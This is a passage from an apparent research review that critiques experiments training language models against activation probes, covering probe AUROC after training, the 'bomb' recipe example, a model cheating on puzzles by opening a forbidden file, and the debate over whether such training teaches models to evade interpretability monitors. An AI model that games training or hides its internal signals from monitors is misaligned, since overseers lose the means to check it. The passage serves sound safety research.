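|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Trained against a single linear probe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Trained against a polytope | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

They conclude that training preserved the ability to monitor both properties. The harmfulness examples were recorded answers with existing safety labels, none written by the fine-tuned models. The labels remain valid because harmfulness is a property of the text. But the result shows only that the models still distinguish harmful from harmless text when they read it.

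A small fall in AUROC can also hide a meaningful loss. Suppose a probe combines independent, normally distributed signals. If the activations completely lost a signal that could reach an AUROC of 0.71 by itself, the probe's AUROC would fall only from 0.88 to 0.85. With 250 examples per class, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.016, so the same fall could equally be noise.

The team also tested the probes on the harmful and benign prompts used for fine-tuning. AUROC was 0.91 to 1.00, but the original model, not the fine-tuned one, had written the answers. On an independent test set, AUROC for harmfulness was 0.93 to 0.99. The harmful examples in that set came from a benchmark of security risks and the harmless ones from Alpaca, so a probe could do well by telling the two collections apart. Maruyama and Pace's untrained model scored about 0.9 when the harmless prompts came from Alpaca,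 so a high score on this kind of data may require little of what a model learns in training.

For dishonesty, the probes scored 0.99 to 1.00 on an independent set of lies told in a game. On the pressure prompts used to measure honesty, they scored only 0.69 to 0.72, compared with 0.73 for the original model, so training made an already weak probe only slightly worse. The figures of 0.98 and 0.99 come from lies the model was instructed to tell, so they are weak evidence of how well the probes would monitor the kind of dishonesty that the training was meant to reduce.

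### A harmful request answered with a recipe

Libon and colleagues did not test the model's altered responses beyond a single example. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the fine-tuned Llama treated "bomb" as a cooking term and gave a recipe. They fitted a new linear probe to this model and scored each token of its answer. The average score was 0.37, which they count as benign, but the highest scores were on the word "bomb". They interpret this as evidence that the harmful concept remained detectable.

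The example allows at least two other explanations. The probe may respond to the word "bomb", as a word-count classifier would. Or the activations at that word may carry information from the earlier request but not about the answer. A useful control would be to ask the same model for a recipe for hot-chocolate bombs. If "bomb" scored just as high there, the probe would be responding to the word itself.

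The right score also depends on what the probe is meant to detect. The recipe is harmless, so a probe for harmful answers should give it a low score, and the peak on "bomb" is a small error. A probe for harmful requests, however, should flag the exchange. This probe was fit using labels for answers, so counting the peak as a success would change what the probe is meant to detect.

A proper test would use a conflict set of the fine-tuned model's own answers, containing both harmless reinterpretations with alarming words and harmful answers in mild language. This set is hard to build after successful training because the model gives few harmful answers. The models trained against frozen probes still give many, so they would be a good place to start, although their activations may differ from those of the safer models.

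Fel and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they trained Qwen3.5-9B on number puzzles where it could cheat by opening a forbidden file. Using a probe's score in training nearly eliminated the cheating. Backpropagating through the score cut the original probe's balanced accuracy from 0.98 to 0.57, and refitting restored it to at least 0.97. But these figures came from transcripts written by the original model, because the trained model hardly ever cheated.

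### Probes tested on the model's own toxic responses

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested probes on the model's own responses. They had a version of Gemma-3-1B with no alignment training reply to toxic online comments. A separate text classifier labelled the replies as toxic or not.

Training used the probes in two ways. In preference training, the model generated five replies to each comment and learned to favour the one with the lowest toxicity score over the one with the highest. The scores came from the text classifier, one probe or the average of ten probes. In supervised fine-tuning on toxic comments, the loss included the probe's estimate of toxicity, so the gradient passed through the activations. When there were ten probes, the loss used one at a time, in turn.

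After training, they measured three kinds of probe: those used in training, those held out from it, and those retrained on the new activations.

| Training | Toxic replies | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, text classifier | 11% | | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
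| Supervised, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Before training, about 22% to 23% of replies were toxic. Preference training therefore reduced toxicity. Supervised fine-tuning on the toxic data increased it, and the penalty only slightly limited that increase.

The probes deteriorated most when the preferences came from the text classifier, even though that training didn't use a probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing replies by probe score rewards the model for keeping the features that the probe uses. That's possible, but they ran each condition with only one random seed. If they calculated the AUROCs on the same 100 replies as the toxicity rates, only about 11 of the replies behind the retrained probes' 0.770 were toxic, and its uncertainty is roughly ±0.17.

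The paper concludes that an ensemble adds little when a developer can retrain a single probe. The supervised results support this. After the model was trained against one probe, retraining raised AUROC from 0.942 to 0.973. The preference results are less clear, because training against ten probes gave much better held-out and retrained scores than training against one, and retraining didn't improve on the held-out probes in any of the three conditions.

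The ten probes also show why weight angles need a baseline. Wehner and Fritz fitted each one to a different sample of 500 replies from the same model, and the average cosine between their weights was 0.25, an angle of about 76 degrees. Libon and colleagues reused the same examples for each refit, so different samples can't explain their 90-degree turn. Still, the ten probes show that probes for the same property can have very different weights.

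### When a new linear probe is not enough

A refit linear probe can also miss information that is still there. Fel and colleagues trained an image model to classify birds while using LEACE to remove linear information about the background at one layer. A new linear probe for the background scored 0.59 at that layer, but a nonlinear one scored above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes worked again. The model had kept the information in how the activations varied together instead of in their averages.

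They therefore recommend testing in stages: the original probe, a new linear probe, a nonlinear probe, a probe at another layer, and finally a separate model that reads the text. In their harmfulness experiments, nonlinear probes raised AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.04, about as much as in models trained without a harmfulness penalty, so there was little sign that the models had begun to represent harmfulness nonlinearly.

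A successful refit for a narrow task may also be weak evidence that a refitted probe can track a broader property. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) summarises experiments by Taufeeque and colleagues in which models learned coding tasks by reinforcement learning. Probes refitted for that domain still separated code that cheated from honest code, but refitted probes for general deception did much worse.

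### The dispute over training on internal signals

Critics call training on internal signals "the most forbidden technique". They mainly argue that probes and similar tools should serve as a held-out test of whether training worked. If the developer trains on the test, a good result may mean only that the model has learned to pass it. The forum post *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* raises this objection to Goodfire, whose researchers wrote the Fel et al. paper, and argues that training pressure on an interpretability technique eventually degrades it.

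In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that all training puts pressure on some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour. Developers already train on outputs, and he thinks experiments should determine whether internal signals are more fragile. These signals might also help specify things that outputs don't reveal, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew it was in training.

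One respondent to Nanda argues that a developer who trains on a model's outputs can still check its written reasoning and then its activations, but after training on activations, there may be nothing left to check. The respondent also worries that companies will use a profitable method until someone proves it harmful. Nanda answers that "internals" covers many tools, and breaking linear probes might leave others intact.

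Nanda was more worried about regularly retrained probes than frozen ones. A frozen probe might fail without preventing a later refit, but repeated retraining could push the model towards representations that no probe can easily read. Libon and colleagues tested this over 50 steps. At the best layer, new probes scored within 0.01 of each other whether the training probes had been frozen, updated or retrained. Some later layers became harder to read when the training probes were retrained. Fel and colleagues trained Mistral through the probe for 400 updates. The original probe's AUROC was then 0.30, but new linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87. Both results are evidence against a rapid loss of readability, but both experiments were far smaller than training at a leading AI company.

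*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) largely accepts that the critics' argument holds for language models, but defends a narrower possibility modelled on the brain, in which a system's beliefs and desires are separate and learn in different ways. An internal signal could then shape the desires without directly changing the beliefs it measures. Byrnes later added that such a system could still learn to repeat a deceptive plan that happened not to trigger the signal.

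Using a probe's score only as a reward partly resembles this design, since no gradient passes directly through the scored activations. The original probe holds up better under rewards, which fits Byrnes's reasoning. But a language model has no such separation, because the same weights produce both its activations and its answers, and reward training changes all of those weights.

Both sides' concerns give a developer reason to reserve a second set of probes, texts and labels before training begins. This set should use different sources and layers from the training probes, and the developer should add the trained model's answers once they exist. The developer also has to avoid using the set to choose between checkpoints, because picking the one with the best score also optimises against the test.
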